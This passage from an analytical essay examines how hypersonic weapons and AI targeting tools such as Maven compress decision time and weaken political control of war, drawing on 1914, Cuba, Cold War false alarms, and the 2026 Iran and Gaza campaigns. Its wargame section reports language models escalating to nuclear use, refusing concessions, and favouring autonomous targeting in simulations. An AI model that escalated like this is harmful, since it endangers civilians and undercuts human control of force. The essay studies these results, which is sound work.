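AI might recover some of that time by interpreting sensor data faster. In *Warfare at AI Speed and the Extended Meaningful Human Control Problem*, Amoroso, Mauri and Tamburrini (2026) doubt that this would gain leaders much time. A system with an excellent test record can still make a rare mistake, and a single false detection could start a nuclear war, so people would have to check the output. Checking is slow when nobody can see how the software reached its answer, and it may use up the minutes that the software saved. They support this objection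 with reasoning rather than measurements. It seems strongest for finally judging whether an attack is real, and weaker for routine work such as identifying the many harmless launches that warning crews examine every day.

### Weapons and sensors in 2026

Russia announced in December 2019 that it had activated two long-range missiles carrying Avangard, a nuclear-armed glider. Each missile reportedly carries one glider, although it can carry six ordinary warheads instead. According to the Congressional Research Service, some analysts expect Russia to deploy only small numbers of Avangards, which would add little to its existing arsenal.

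China has deployed the DF-17 and has reportedly tested a glider that a rocket first carried into orbit. A glider launched this way could approach the United States over the South Pole and avoid the sensors that watch the northern routes. This would cut warning time at intercontinental range, but the route would be the reason, not the glider's speed.

The United States is not known to be developing gliders for nuclear warheads. The Pentagon's budget request for hypersonic weapons fell from $6.9 billion for fiscal year 2025 to $3.9 billion for 2026.

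Combat has not yet tested the claim about how much time leaders have. Russia has fired its air-launched Kinzhal missile at Ukraine since March 2022, but the Kinzhal is closer to a ballistic missile than to a long-range glider, and it has carried conventional warheads in a war already under way. Ukrainian crews have had to react within minutes, but their government has not had to decide before impact whether to go to war.

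Newer sensors are designed mainly to track gliders well enough for them to be shot down. The US Missile Defense Agency launched two prototype tracking satellites in February 2024, and the planned American defence system, Golden Dome, is supposed to track and engage hypersonic weapons. Experts disagree about whether that is feasible and what it would cost. Better tracking would help identify a glider's target, but it would not lengthen the flight.

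### Who loses time

Gliders do not sharply reduce the flight time of an intercontinental attack on the United States or Russia, but they could leave American and Russian leaders uncertain about the target and perhaps without early confirmation by radar. Leaders who depend on ground radar would lose most of their warning. The United States and Russia have had infrared satellites to detect launches since the 1970s, while China was reportedly still developing its own system, with Russian help, when Tracy and Wright wrote.

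An attack on the leaders themselves is a more serious problem than an attack on missile silos, and Chambers and colleagues call it the most worrisome threat for decision time. Washington is close to the Atlantic, so a missile launched from a submarine could reach it quickly. If a glider's destination were unclear, the president would have to assume that the capital might be the target. He might then have to decide during an evacuation, when secure communications are far less reliable, as Blair notes.

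In a regional war, the loss of warning time first affects missile defence crews and base commanders who want to get aircraft off the ground. The Congressional Research Service's *Hypersonic Missile Defense* notes that late detection by radar leaves minimal time to launch interceptors. After a conventional strike on an airfield, a president or prime minister can still decide whether to widen the war, unless the government has already authorised an automatic response.

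Political leaders may feel pressure to act quickly even before a missile is launched. The Congressional Research Service describes a crisis in which both sides have weapons that can promptly destroy important, well-defended targets, and each comes to believe that it must strike first. American gliders that could reach China's nuclear forces might put this pressure on leaders in Beijing even if they carried conventional warheads. The decision-time formula doesn't measure this pressure because it covers only the time after launch.

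## What past crises show about time and the quality of decisions

The number of minutes a president has to decide matters only if more time would lead to better decisions, and the historical evidence that it does is mixed. The evidence is hard to interpret partly because a good decision is not the same as a good outcome. Leaders decide well if they look at the evidence they can get, compare several options, think about how the other side will respond and keep some way of changing course. The outcome also depends on the enemy and on luck, so a crisis can lead to war despite careful decisions or end well despite careless ones.

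### Stress and the clock in July 1914

Political scientists have made shortage of time part of the definition of a crisis. In 1963 Charles Hermann defined a crisis as a situation that threatens leaders' high-priority goals, leaves them little time to respond before the choice they face changes, and takes them by surprise. *Crises in World Politics* (1982) notes that Hermann later dropped the requirement of surprise but kept that of short time. Under this definition, a government that waits too long still has a choice to make, but probably among worse options.

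Ole Holsti studied what this pressure does to leaders by analysing the messages that European statesmen wrote in the summer of 1914. In *Crisis, Escalation, War* (1972) and earlier articles, he found that as the crisis worsened, they wrote more about time pressure and thought less about the distant future. They also saw their own options closing but believed that their enemies still had a choice. Each government could therefore conclude that keeping the peace was up to somebody else. The messages are imperfect evidence, since a minister who writes that he has no alternative may be making excuses, but the pattern fits the events of the last week before the war well.

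The weeks before that were slow. After a Bosnian Serb assassinated Archduke Franz Ferdinand, the heir to the Austro-Hungarian throne, on June 28, Austria-Hungary waited 25 days to send Serbia an ultimatum. Its leaders used those days to secure Germany's promise of support, win over the reluctant Hungarian prime minister and draft demands they expected Serbia to refuse. They also waited for the French president to leave St Petersburg, so that France and Russia could not plan a response face to face. They then gave Serbia 48 hours to reply. Austria-Hungary declared war on July 28, although its chief of staff had warned that the army could not begin a full campaign until about August 12.

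In 1914, Austria-Hungary's leaders had the most time to decide. They used it to arrange a war, then set Serbia a deadline that left other governments little time to respond. Twelve days passed between the ultimatum and Britain's entry into the war. Some leaders reconsidered during those days. The German emperor, Wilhelm II, read Serbia's conciliatory reply on the morning of July 28, decided that it removed any reason for war, and proposed that Austria-Hungary stop after taking Belgrade. Austria-Hungary declared war the same day, before the proposal arrived. The Russian tsar, Nicholas II, cancelled a general mobilisation on the evening of July 29 after a telegram from Wilhelm, but his ministers and generals persuaded him to order it again the next afternoon.

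More time might well have helped Wilhelm, who had changed his mind but still had to get word to Vienna. It's less clear that it would have helped Nicholas, who spent his extra day hearing the same advisers make the same arguments about the danger of mobilising late.

### Thirteen days in October 1962

The Cuban missile crisis is the best-known case for giving leaders time to decide. American analysts identified Soviet missiles in aerial photographs of Cuba on October 15, 1962. President Kennedy learned of them the next morning and met before noon with a group of advisers later called the Executive Committee, or ExComm. The group leaned towards an air strike that day, and Kennedy said the United States would certainly take out the missiles. By October 18 several advisers had moved towards a naval blockade, which would stop further deliveries and leave the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev,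 a chance to back down. Kennedy chose the blockade on October 20 and announced it two days later.

In between, the advisers found out how large a "limited" strike would have to be, argued over whether a surprise attack would look like Pearl Harbor, and considered what Khrushchev might do to Berlin in return. On October 21 the general who would have commanded the strike told Kennedy that he couldn't promise to destroy every missile. ExComm's recorded meetings totaled 43 hours, according to *AI Arms and Influence* (Payne, 2026).

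Kennedy's meeting with congressional leaders on October 22 allows a rough comparison between quick and longer deliberation. He briefed them about two hours before he spoke on television, and Senators Richard Russell and William Fulbright urged him to invade Cuba. They had almost no time to think, and their view was close to the one ExComm had held on its first day. But more time didn't change everyone's mind, since the Joint Chiefs of Staff, the heads of the armed services, still wanted an air strike after a week of argument.

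Kennedy had a week to decide partly because the missiles in Cuba were not all ready to fire, and partly because his government kept their discovery secret. Secrecy gave him time by keeping Congress out of the decision. A president today might struggle to keep such a discovery secret, since commercial satellites photograph military sites and the pictures circulate quickly.

The outcome also makes the decision look slightly better than it was. The Americans did not know that the Soviet force in Cuba numbered around 40,000 and had short-range nuclear weapons to use against an invasion, so the blockade turned out to be wiser than ExComm could have known. But the blockade was dangerous too. On October 27, American crews enforcing it dropped small explosive charges to force a Soviet submarine to surface, without knowing that it carried a nuclear torpedo. If the captain had fired it, the same 43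 hours of discussion would have led to a catastrophe.

### Minutes to check an alarm

During the false missile alarms of the Cold War, officers had minutes rather than days, and they used that time to check whether the warnings were real. On November 9, 1979, data from a training exercise got into the live warning system at NORAD, and screens there and at the Pentagon showed a massive Soviet attack. Fighters took off, as did the president's emergency command plane, though the president was not aboard. Officers contacted the radar and satellite stations, which had detected nothing, and concluded within about six minutes that there was no attack.

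On June 3, 1980, a faulty computer chip put false, constantly changing numbers of missiles on US warning screens. Bomber crews started their engines before officers established that the sensors had detected no launches. Robert Gates, later the US defence secretary, wrote in a memoir that during one of the alarms of this period (accounts differ on which), an aide woke Zbigniew Brzezinski, President Carter's national security adviser, to report 220 missiles. The aide called again to say that there were 2,200. Brzezinski was about to telephone Carter when he learned in a third call that the alarm was false.

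On September 26, 1983, a new Soviet satellite system reported one American missile launch and then four more. The satellites had probably picked up sunlight reflected from high clouds. The duty officer, Stanislav Petrov, told his superiors that the system had malfunctioned, although he wasn't sure. He reasoned that the United States would not start a nuclear war with only five missiles, and he distrusted the new equipment. Ground radars could not yet have detected real missiles, so Petrov had to make his report before anyone could confirm it.

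A few minutes were enough in the American cases because officers could settle the question quickly using a separate source of evidence. Without other sensors to consult, an extra half hour might have done little except make them more anxious. The outcome in Petrov's case depended more on his judgement and his freedom to use it.

As far as anyone outside the two governments knows, no national leader had to decide anything in these alarms. Another alarm did reach a president in January 1995, when Russian radar operators detected a Norwegian research rocket. Boris Yeltsin said the next day that he had used his nuclear briefcase for the first time, though some specialists doubt that anyone in Moscow took the threat very seriously. These cases therefore provide much more evidence about how warning officers make decisions than about how presidents do.

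### India and Pakistan in May 2025

Gunmen killed 26 people near Pahalgam, in Indian-administered Kashmir, on April 22, 2025. India blamed Pakistan, which denied involvement. India waited fifteen days before attacking. In that time it suspended a treaty on sharing the waters of the Indus, briefed foreign governments and selected its targets. On April 29 Prime Minister Narendra Modi let the armed forces choose how and when to respond. In the early hours of May 7, India struck nine sites in Pakistan and Pakistani-administered Kashmir. It described them as terrorist infrastructure and said it had avoided military facilities.

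After that, events moved much faster. In less than four days, the two nuclear-armed countries fought with aircraft, missiles and large numbers of drones, and attacked each other's air bases. On the afternoon of May 10, the two countries' heads of military operations spoke by telephone, and a ceasefire took effect less than two hours later. The United States, whose officials had been calling both governments, claimed credit for the ceasefire, while India denied that anyone had mediated.

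In this crisis, India decided to attack after two weeks, and both governments then decided to stop after four days of fighting. This is roughly the opposite of what one would expect if haste caused war and deliberation prevented it. The two weeks may still have improved India's decision, for example by giving planners time to choose a limited set of targets, but the records that would settle this are secret. Both governments may also have stopped so soon because the fighting had shown them where the crisis was heading.

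### What five hundred crises can show

Four cases are too few to show what usually happens. The largest collection of cases, the International Crisis Behavior Project's *Version 16*, covers 512 international crises between 1918 and 2021. It counts each state's experience of a crisis as a separate "crisis actor", for a total of 1,131.

The way the International Crisis Behavior Project codes crises limits what its data can show about time. In the project's codebook, *International Crisis Behavior Project, 1918–2001*, Brecher and Wilkenfeld (2003) count a state as being in crisis only if its top leaders perceived a threat to basic values, a high probability of fighting and a finite time in which to respond. Every case therefore involves some time pressure, and there are no unhurried disputes for comparison. Brecher and Wilkenfeld also record how many days passed between when a state perceived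 the trigger and when it made its main response, counting the day of the trigger as day one. A government that responded in ten minutes and one that took ten hours would both get a 1 if they acted the same day. The variable also measures the time leaders took, which may be much less than the time they had.

The codebook has a four-point scale for violence, running from none through minor and serious clashes to full-scale war. *Putting the numbers to work* (2005) compared violence with crisis length for crises from 1918 to 1994 and found that states were more likely to use violence in long crises. Violent crises also tended to last longer. Causation could run in either direction, since fighting takes time. A bitter dispute is also likely to be both long and violent. Social unrest, a shared border, an ethnic dimension and a violent trigger also made violence more likely, while democracy made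 it less likely. The result doesn't show that waiting is dangerous, but it does count against the view that longer crises are safer.

States' early moves may matter more than how long they take to decide. Beardsley, Wilkenfeld and colleagues (2024), in *Escalation Management in the Early Stages of International Crisis*, followed 300 crises from 1963 to 2019 through three steps: a challenger's trigger, the defender's response and the challenger's counter-response. When the stakes were low, states tended to answer violence with violence and restraint with restraint. States were best at avoiding unwanted escalation when their moves were non-violent and they could show strength and resolve. This gives a more specific reason to worry about automated responses. A government with a few hours can choose a protest, a blockade or a troop movement, but a defensive weapon with a few seconds can only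 fire or hold fire. If it fires, the country's first move is a violent one.

How much time leaders think they have also matters, apart from how much they really have. Hermann and Dayton (2014), in *Transboundary Crises through the Eyes of Policymakers*, examined 81 cases and found that the urgency and surprise policymakers perceived helped shape how they made decisions. The statesmen Holsti studied likewise responded to the time they thought they had. This suggests that a high-confidence machine forecast of an imminent attack could hurry a cabinet even if the forecast were wrong.

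### Experiments on hurried decisions

Unlike the historical record, experiments can vary the time available for a decision while holding the rest of the situation fixed. In *Shooting From the Hip*, Rathbun, Pomeroy and Kertzer (2025) asked 1,253 American adults to imagine leading the United States while a hostile state massed troops on a smaller neighbour's border. Participants could continue diplomacy or order air strikes. Some were told to try to choose within 15 seconds, while others had to think for at least 30 seconds and weigh the pros and cons. The hurried group took 7 seconds on average and the slow group took 43. Hurry raised the estimated probability of choosing air strikes from 21 to 28 percent.

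An increase of seven percentage points is meaningful, though most people still chose diplomacy when rushed. Rathbun and colleagues could not statistically distinguish the effect from that of telling participants that they had already threatened military consequences, which put their reputation at stake. The slow group was told to deliberate as well as given more time, so the comparison mixes the effects of the two. Without a group that received neither instruction, it is also hard to tell whether haste made people more aggressive or reflection made them less so. Nobody knows whether having six minutes rather than twenty would affect a president the way deciding in 7 seconds rather than 43 affects a volunteer.

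The more aggressive choice is also not necessarily the worse one. Rathbun and colleagues argue that quick, angry retaliation may have evolved because it deters attackers, who can see that their victim isn't weighing the consequences. To see whether officials share this tendency, they analysed 142 million words of American diplomatic records from the Cold War. Words suggesting intuition were more closely associated with the language of deterrence, and words suggesting deliberation with the language of cooperation. This evidence is indirect, since the documents don't record how quickly their writers made up their minds. Petrov's case shows that a quick judgement can also favour restraint, since his was to distrust the alarm.

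Training may reduce some of the errors people make with software. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared participants from the US Military Academy with the general public and found the military group less prone to automation bias. According to the study, however, even well-trained officers could go wrong if standing procedures called for more trust in an algorithm than its accuracy justified. This matters for political control because ministers approve or inherit such procedures, and most ministers have had no comparable training.

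### Wargames at machine speed

Wargames come closest to testing what happens when machines set the pace. RAND's *Deterrence in the Age of Thinking Machines* (2020), by Wong, Yurchak and colleagues, describes the most cited one. Players could choose how much autonomy to give their forces' systems, and they used that choice to signal resolve, much as a government might move an aircraft carrier. The speed of the autonomous systems then led to escalation that the players had not intended. This is troubling because the setting that signals the most resolve may also leave a leader the least opportunity to intervene. But a single exploratory game could show only that such escalation can happen, not how often it would or whether slower machines would have prevented it.

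In *Human vs. Machine*, Lamparth, Corso and colleagues (2024) used many more players and studied judgement instead of speed. In their game, 214 national security experts, in 48 teams, played advisers to an American president during a confrontation with Chinese vessels near Taiwan. Each team made two moves, with 21 possible actions in all. In the second move, they dealt with the aftermath of an AI-enabled weapon that had misfired and caused Chinese casualties. Lamparth and colleagues then had three OpenAI language models simulate teams in the same game, running 80 games for each configuration.

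GPT-3.5 matched the frequency of the humans' choices on 16 of the 21 actions, GPT-4 on 10 and GPT-4o on 9. The models were more inclined than people to hold fire until fired upon, but GPT-4 and GPT-4o were also more willing than people to let the AI weapon choose targets. The simulated players disagreed oddly little, whereas a real ExComm is useful largely because its members disagree. Describing the players as pacifists or "aggressive sociopaths" made no significant difference.

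In the game, the president's priorities were, in order, to protect American personnel, limit damage to the fleet and avoid escalation. When Lamparth and colleagues included these priorities in the briefing, GPT-3.5 fired on Chinese vessels more often than when they left them out, possibly because it gave too much weight to the first priority. A leader who wrote those instructions to restrain the model would have made it fire more often. The three models are now old, so the result is better read as a reason to test how a system interprets orders than as a forecast of what current systems would do.

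*Infinite Potential* (Smith, Boudreaux and colleagues, 2025) describes four runs of a later RAND exercise in which people played the senior committee of the US National Security Council during an AI-driven crisis. Games like this show how officials might use a meeting, but four runs of one scenario cannot isolate the effect of time. Other researchers have replaced the human players with AI models. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026), for example, tests leading models on nuclear escalation and arms control.

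Payne came closest to testing the effect of deadlines. GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash played the leaders of rival nuclear powers in 21 games (329 turns in total), nine of them open-ended and twelve with a deadline. On Payne's escalation scale, 450 meant using tactical nuclear weapons and 1,000 meant all-out nuclear war. GPT-5.2's median peak score was 175 in the open-ended games and 900 in those with deadlines. Claude's was around 850 in both. None of the models ever chose a concession, even when losing.

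GPT-5.2's change is weaker evidence that time pressure causes escalation than it appears, for two reasons. Payne built the deadlines into particular scenarios, so the games with deadlines also had different stories and stakes, and Payne acknowledges that the effects cannot be fully separated. More importantly, the deadline was a final turn, which limited how many moves a model had left but not how long it could reason about each one. A player about to lose for good on the last turn has a reason to gamble even with unlimited time to think. Human leaders face that incentive too, and more time to deliberate would not remove it.

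League and Dawson (2026), in *Where Does AI Escalation Come From?*, suspect that the rules of these games produce much of the aggression. In their own game, AI players running two nuclear-armed states set their own goals and described their moves freely. The players found ways out of the crisis, even when one side was given extra nuclear weapons. When League and Dawson ordered that side to settle the dispute on its own terms, the players used nuclear weapons. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I’m Sorry, Dave. I’m Afraid I Can’t De-escalate*, put more of the blame on training texts full of writing about coercion and deterrence. League and Dawson ran their game only a few times and say the results cannot settle the question. If they are right, though, a political leader's choice of objective could matter more than the speed of the AI system pursuing it.

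### Time for what?

The comparison between the July Crisis of 1914 and the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, often used to argue for slowing decisions down, is weaker than it looks. It holds that statesmen rushed into war in 1914 and negotiated their way out of one in 1962, but the 1914 crisis lasted more than five weeks, nearly three times as long as the thirteen days of 1962. Russia massed troops around Ukraine for months before it invaded in February 2022, which gave other governments ample time to see the invasion coming and to negotiate. That time did not prevent the invasion, because Putin had the power to stop it but wanted it to go ahead.

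Leaders also impose deadlines for political reasons that have little to do with the speed of military technology. In March 2003, after months of public argument about whether to invade, President George W. Bush gave Saddam Hussein 48 hours to leave Iraq. A short deadline can pressure an opponent, satisfy an impatient ally or make use of troops who can't stay deployed indefinitely.

Extra time is most valuable when it could bring information that would change the decision, such as a radar report or a general's admission that a strike might not work, and when the person deciding is willing to be persuaded. It is least valuable to leaders who have already decided on war, since they will use it to move troops and line up allies. Their opponents can see this mobilisation and be warned by it, but it can also frighten them into mobilising too.

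Famous crises are also hard to learn from because people remember them for how they ended. In the winter of 1912–13, during the First Balkan War, Austria-Hungary and Russia kept extra troops near their common border for months, and some of the men who would decide for war in 1914 were already arguing for it. In March 1913 the two governments agreed to send many of the soldiers home. Finding out whether time prevents wars requires studying crises like this one alongside July 1914, including the arguments that the advocates of war lost.

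## Political control of targeting when targets come by the thousand

Once a war begins, political leaders struggle with the number of targeting decisions as well as their speed, because an air force may choose hundreds of targets a day. Bombing any one of them can kill civilians, anger an ally or draw in another country. Leaders have tried to control targeting by picking targets themselves, letting allied governments veto targets, and requiring higher approval for strikes likely to kill many civilians.

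### From Johnson's lunches to Rumsfeld's number

President Lyndon Johnson is the standard example of a leader who picked targets himself. During Operation Rolling Thunder, the bombing of North Vietnam from 1965 to 1968, he reviewed lists of proposed targets with his secretaries of state and defense, often over Tuesday lunches. No military officer regularly attended the lunches until late 1967. Johnson feared that a strike on the wrong port or airfield could bring China or the Soviet Union into the war.

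Even Johnson left most targeting decisions to others. He decided on fixed targets such as bridges and power stations, but most sorties were "armed reconnaissance". For these, he approved a category of target and an area, and pilots searched the area for trucks, trains and boats and attacked what they found.

In NATO's air war over Kosovo in 1999, nineteen governments had to agree on the broad stages of the campaign, and a few of them also reviewed individual targets. French President Jacques Chirac held back strikes on bridges in Belgrade. American air commanders complained about the delays, but the vetoes kept targets off the list.

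A political leader's veto could not correct a target file that was wrong. On May 7, 1999, American bombs meant for a Yugoslav military supply agency hit the Chinese embassy and killed three people. CIA officers had located the agency at the wrong address, and military databases still listed the embassy at its pre-1996 location. According to American press accounts, the target was described as a warehouse when it went to President Clinton for approval.

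For the 2003 invasion of Iraq, the Pentagon required Donald Rumsfeld, the secretary of defense, to approve any strike expected to kill more than about 30 civilians. The air commander, Michael Moseley, said afterwards that planners had proposed more than fifty such strikes and that Rumsfeld had approved them all. The approvals alone don't show whether the rule restrained commanders, who may have abandoned strikes they expected him to refuse, or reduced the expected deaths by using a smaller bomb or striking at a later hour.

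### The path of a target

For a target known in advance, the American procedure runs roughly like this:

| Step | Who acts | Where a civilian official can intervene |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives and rules | President, defense secretary, theatre commander | Directly, by choosing war aims, target categories and rules of engagement |
| Nomination | An analyst or a unit, sometimes prompted by software | Only through the categories chosen earlier |
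| Development and vetting | Analysts establish what the place is and who uses it | By staffing the checks and setting how recent the evidence must be |
| Validation | Staff officers and military lawyers | By adding places to the no-strike list |
| Casualty estimate | Specialists who match a weapon to the target | By setting the threshold |
| Approval | A commander, or for sensitive targets the secretary or president | Directly, but only for targets that get that far |
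| Strike | A crew | By ordering a halt, if the order arrives in time |
| Assessment | Analysts and investigators | By ordering inquiries, publishing them and changing the rules |

When a target appears suddenly, commanders can compress all of this into minutes. In either case, a civilian official usually sees an individual target only at the approval step. By then, analysts have already chosen how to describe the place in the file, as they had for Clinton.

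### The first day of the Iran war

The United States and Israel attacked Iran on February 28, 2026. American forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with the help of the Maven Smart System, the targeting software that grew out of Project Maven. CSIS's *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?* calls this ten times what was possible before the system existed. That multiple seems too high, since American and British forces fired around 500 cruise missiles and flew some 1,700 sorties on the heaviest early day of the 2003 invasion.

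The reduction in staff is better documented. According to CSIS, an American corps using Maven in exercises in 2023 and 2024 matched the performance of the best targeting cell of the 2003 Iraq war with about 20 people, compared with more than 2,000 for the earlier cell. The software, built by Palantir, puts satellite images, drone video, radar and other data on a single map and labels possible targets. It also ranks the aircraft and weapons available for a strike, and the user can order the strike from the same screen.

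The campaign slowed but remained rapid. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* cites a White House count of more than 13,000 targets in 38 days, or about 340 a day.

Maven also used Claude, Anthropic's large language model, and accounts of Claude's role differ. The Decoder, summarising the Washington Post and the Guardian, describes a system that suggested hundreds of targets, ranked them, recommended weapons and evaluated the legal grounds for a strike. Albergotti (2026), in *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike*, reports that Claude had the smaller role of scanning and summarising documents, and that the military's AI mostly helps to identify unknown or moving targets. Both accounts could be right, since Maven has many parts. The Pentagon and Palantir declined to comment on its performance in the war, according to Al-Monitor (2026).

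Civilian leaders tried to decide which model the military would use. After Anthropic refused to drop contract terms that barred Claude's use for mass domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using it within six months. Responsible Statecraft's *US used 'Claude' to strike over 1000 targets in first 24 hours* notes that American forces were still using Claude in the war. Emil Michael, a senior Pentagon official, said he could not easily turn on other models because connecting one to classified systems takes a lot of work. Changing the software may therefore take longer than the war's heaviest fighting, even though a president can change a rule of engagement in an afternoon.

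### Eighty-six seconds, corrected

Critics of the campaign's pace can start from a simple division:

> 24 × 3,600 seconds ÷ 1,000 targets = 86.4 seconds per target

This is the average interval between targets, not the time anyone spent examining one. Fixed military sites in Iran probably came from a list that the United States had compiled over decades, Albergotti reports, and military lawyers scrutinise that list. In normal practice, reviewers also look at each target again in the 24 to 48 hours before a strike. They work in parallel, so a better estimate of the time available is:

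> time per target = reviewers × hours worked ÷ targets

If 2,000 people divided 1,000 targets among themselves and each worked twelve hours, each target would get 24 hours of work on average. With 20 people, it would get about 14 minutes. These figures are hypothetical, since nobody has published how many people reviewed targets in the real campaign, and much of a cell's work isn't review. But they show a weakness in the correction. Parallel work gives each target more time only if there are enough people, and the software's main selling point is that a commander needs fewer of them.

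Approval before the war also helps less as the war goes on. Mark Montgomery, a retired admiral quoted in The Innovator's *The Rise Of Killer Machines*, estimated that the military was processing about a thousand potential targets a day, with possibly less than four hours before the next strike. Targets found that quickly have not had years of scrutiny. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) cites Axios reporting that by July the American commander was telling Washington that his forces had mostly exhausted the list.

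A defense secretary can review only one target at a time. At five minutes each, 1,000 targets would take more than 83 hours, so nobody could review the targets for the first day of the Iran war the way Johnson reviewed targets at his lunches. If a threshold referred only 2% of them to the secretary, the review would take 100 minutes.

### The school in Minab

On the first morning of the war, at least two missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, in southern Iran. Airwars (2026), which records civilian casualties, has identified at least 157 dead by name, 123 of them children. The local prosecutor counted 156.

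The school shared a block with Revolutionary Guard navy buildings, which Just Security describes as a lawful target. A wall had separated the school from the Guard's compound for about a decade. Crust News' *Hegseth Buries the Minab School Report Until After the Midterms* (2026) summarises a preliminary finding, obtained by the New York Times, that American forces took the coordinates from an outdated Defense Intelligence Agency database, in which the school still belonged to the Guard's compound.

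Albergotti's sources, who are former officers and people familiar with the campaign, blame human analysts. Satellite images showed the new walls and a separate entrance, and an internet search would have turned up the school. By their account, more AI might have prevented the strike, because software can compare old and new images pixel by pixel. But the sources were largely describing normal practice and could not say whether anyone had asked for such a comparison.

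Other accounts put more blame on people who had reason to recheck the target. Three sources told CNN that officers, for "expediency", ignored repeated alerts in the target-development platform to re-verify the old intelligence, according to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals*. The Decoder cites a Los Angeles Times report that the military had also missed a note identifying the site as a school.

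Political decisions had meanwhile shrunk the Pentagon's centre for protecting civilians, which went from 40 staff to nine during 2025, according to The Intercept (2026). NPR (2026) cautioned that nobody could attribute the strike directly to the cuts. But *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026) cites a Bloomberg investigation which found that the Pentagon's unreleased review listed staffing cuts among the causes, along with flawed intelligence, outdated images and overreliance on AI.

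These explanations are mostly compatible. Analysts failed to correct a record, officers passed over the alerts, and fewer specialists remained to object. AI's contribution is the least clear, because "overreliance" could mean that reviewers trusted the software too much or that the Pentagon expected it to replace reviewers. *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (Crootof, 2026) places the strike in a series that includes American attacks in Afghanistan on a hospital in 2015 and a family in 2021. The enemy's speed explains very little, because the school was a fixed site, the United States helped choose the day the war began, and planners could have checked the building weeks earlier.

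The official inquiry has produced findings but no public report. In April, investigators submitted the findings to Central Command, which runs American operations in the Middle East, according to a US official in a CNN report carried by Egypt Independent. The official attributed the later delay to failures that went back years and involved several layers of the system. On July 13, senators led by Kirsten Gillibrand demanded the findings within a week (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*). In October, Bloomberg reported that advisers to Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth had told staff to expect no release before the midterm elections on November 3. The Pentagon had still published nothing by November 26, according to O'Connor.

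In September, a UN fact-finding mission found reasonable grounds to believe the strike was a war crime, and the State Department rejected its report as not credible. Investigators thus had enough time to review the strike, but the department under review controlled when voters could read the result.

### Gaza and the moving threshold

Israel's war in Gaza shows how much can change when an army raises its casualty threshold. In April 2024, the Israeli outlets +972 Magazine and Local Call published accounts from six intelligence officers who had worked with a program called Lavender. It scored residents of Gaza by how likely they were to belong to an armed group, and at one point had marked as many as 37,000 people. Officers said that a sample check had found about one in ten identifications wrong, and that they often checked only that the target was a man. They said the army accepted 15 or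 20 civilian deaths for each junior militant it targeted. The Israeli military denied using AI to identify militants, described the program as a database for cross-checking intelligence, and said analysts examined each target independently.

The New York Times reported in December 2024 that Israel had loosened its limits on how many civilians officers could endanger in a strike. In earlier conflicts, officers could sometimes endanger up to five civilians, and only rarely ten or more. On October 7, 2023, hours after Hamas attacked Israel, the military leadership allowed mid-ranking officers to endanger up to 20 in each strike, including strikes on ordinary fighters. The next day it set a combined limit of 500 endangered civilians a day, then removed that limit two days later. In November it halved the per-strike limit for attacks on low-ranking militants who posed no immediate threat. The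 military acknowledged that its rules had changed after October 7 but said they remained lawful.

These decisions governed thousands of strikes, and each took a single order. A cabinet has time to debate such an order even if it never has time to review individual targets. According to the New York Times, the military leadership issued the October 7 order, and it is unclear how closely ministers examined it.

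### Do officers defer to the software?

Automation bias, the tendency to trust a computer's output, can lead people to follow a wrong recommendation despite contrary evidence or to overlook a problem the software has not flagged. The Innovator calls this bias well documented, but much of the evidence comes from settings such as cockpits and hospitals.

The evidence about military users is thinner and mixed. Officers' accounts of spending seconds on each of Lavender's suggestions point to the bias, as does the Patriot system's shooting down of friendly aircraft in 2003. But the study that compared US Military Academy participants with the general public found the military group less prone to it. Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn tested 9,000 adults in nine countries on identifying aircraft with an algorithm's help, and reported in 2024 that people who knew a little about AI deferred to it more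 than those who knew a lot. That suggests training would help, although the participants were civilians. None of these experiments tested trained officers working through hundreds of real targets in a shift, which is the condition that matters most.

Minab is a poor example of deferring to a machine. If CNN's sources are right, officers disregarded an automated alert and relied on an old database entry that people had made. Larry Lewis, a former adviser to the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often came from unchallenged false assumptions, and that AI that merely copies existing tasks can speed up such errors.

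### What a leader controls by approving a category or a threshold

A leader who approves "Revolutionary Guard naval bases" as a category decides what kind of thing the forces may destroy, but whether a particular building is treated as part of that category depends on an analyst's file. A casualty threshold also depends on analysts' information, because it is applied to an estimate of casualties. Planners who believed the school was part of a base had no reason to expect 120 children inside, so even under a very strict limit the strike might have gone ahead without being sent to Hegseth.

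A threshold for each strike also permits more total deaths as strikes multiply. Suppose a minister must approve any strike expected to kill more than ten civilians. At 34 strikes a day, commanders could accept up to 340 expected civilian deaths a day without consulting the minister. At 340 strikes a day, roughly the American average in Iran, they could accept 3,400. A minister who approved the threshold when strikes were few has not meaningfully approved the second figure. A daily limit like the one Israel briefly used would cap the total however many strikes there were. A minister can set such a limit in advance, along with a maximum age for the images in a target file.

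Civilian leaders still had considerable control over American targeting in 2026. Hegseth promised "no stupid rules of engagement", and the specialist staff for protecting civilians shrank under his leadership. These were political decisions about how much checking to do, and the military carried them out. But when there are thousands of targets, leaders give up the chance to stop a particular mistake.

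Political leaders can still find out how often mistakes happen, but only if someone counts them. In March 2026, a US official told NPR that Central Command, then striking hundreds of targets a day, had one person assigned to reducing civilian casualties.

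## Controlling escalation and ending a war

A president who can't check each target may still be able to decide how large a war becomes and when it stops. Control over escalation is the ability to hold one's own forces below a chosen level, for instance by keeping them out of a neighbouring country or away from power stations. Control over termination is the ability to make them stop fighting. For both, a leader needs the authority to order a halt and a way to get that order to every unit and weapon still in action.

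Forces may keep fighting after a peace because the news has not reached them or because they do not believe it. The American and British diplomats who ended the War of 1812 knew that news of peace would take months to reach distant ships, so they wrote delays into the treaty. Captains would have to return any ship they captured more than 12 days after ratification near the North American coast, or more than 120 days after it in the remotest waters. In June 1815, months after both governments had made peace, the American warship *Peacock* met a British brig off Java. The British captain said that the war was over, but the American captain had no other source for the news, suspected a trick and opened fire.

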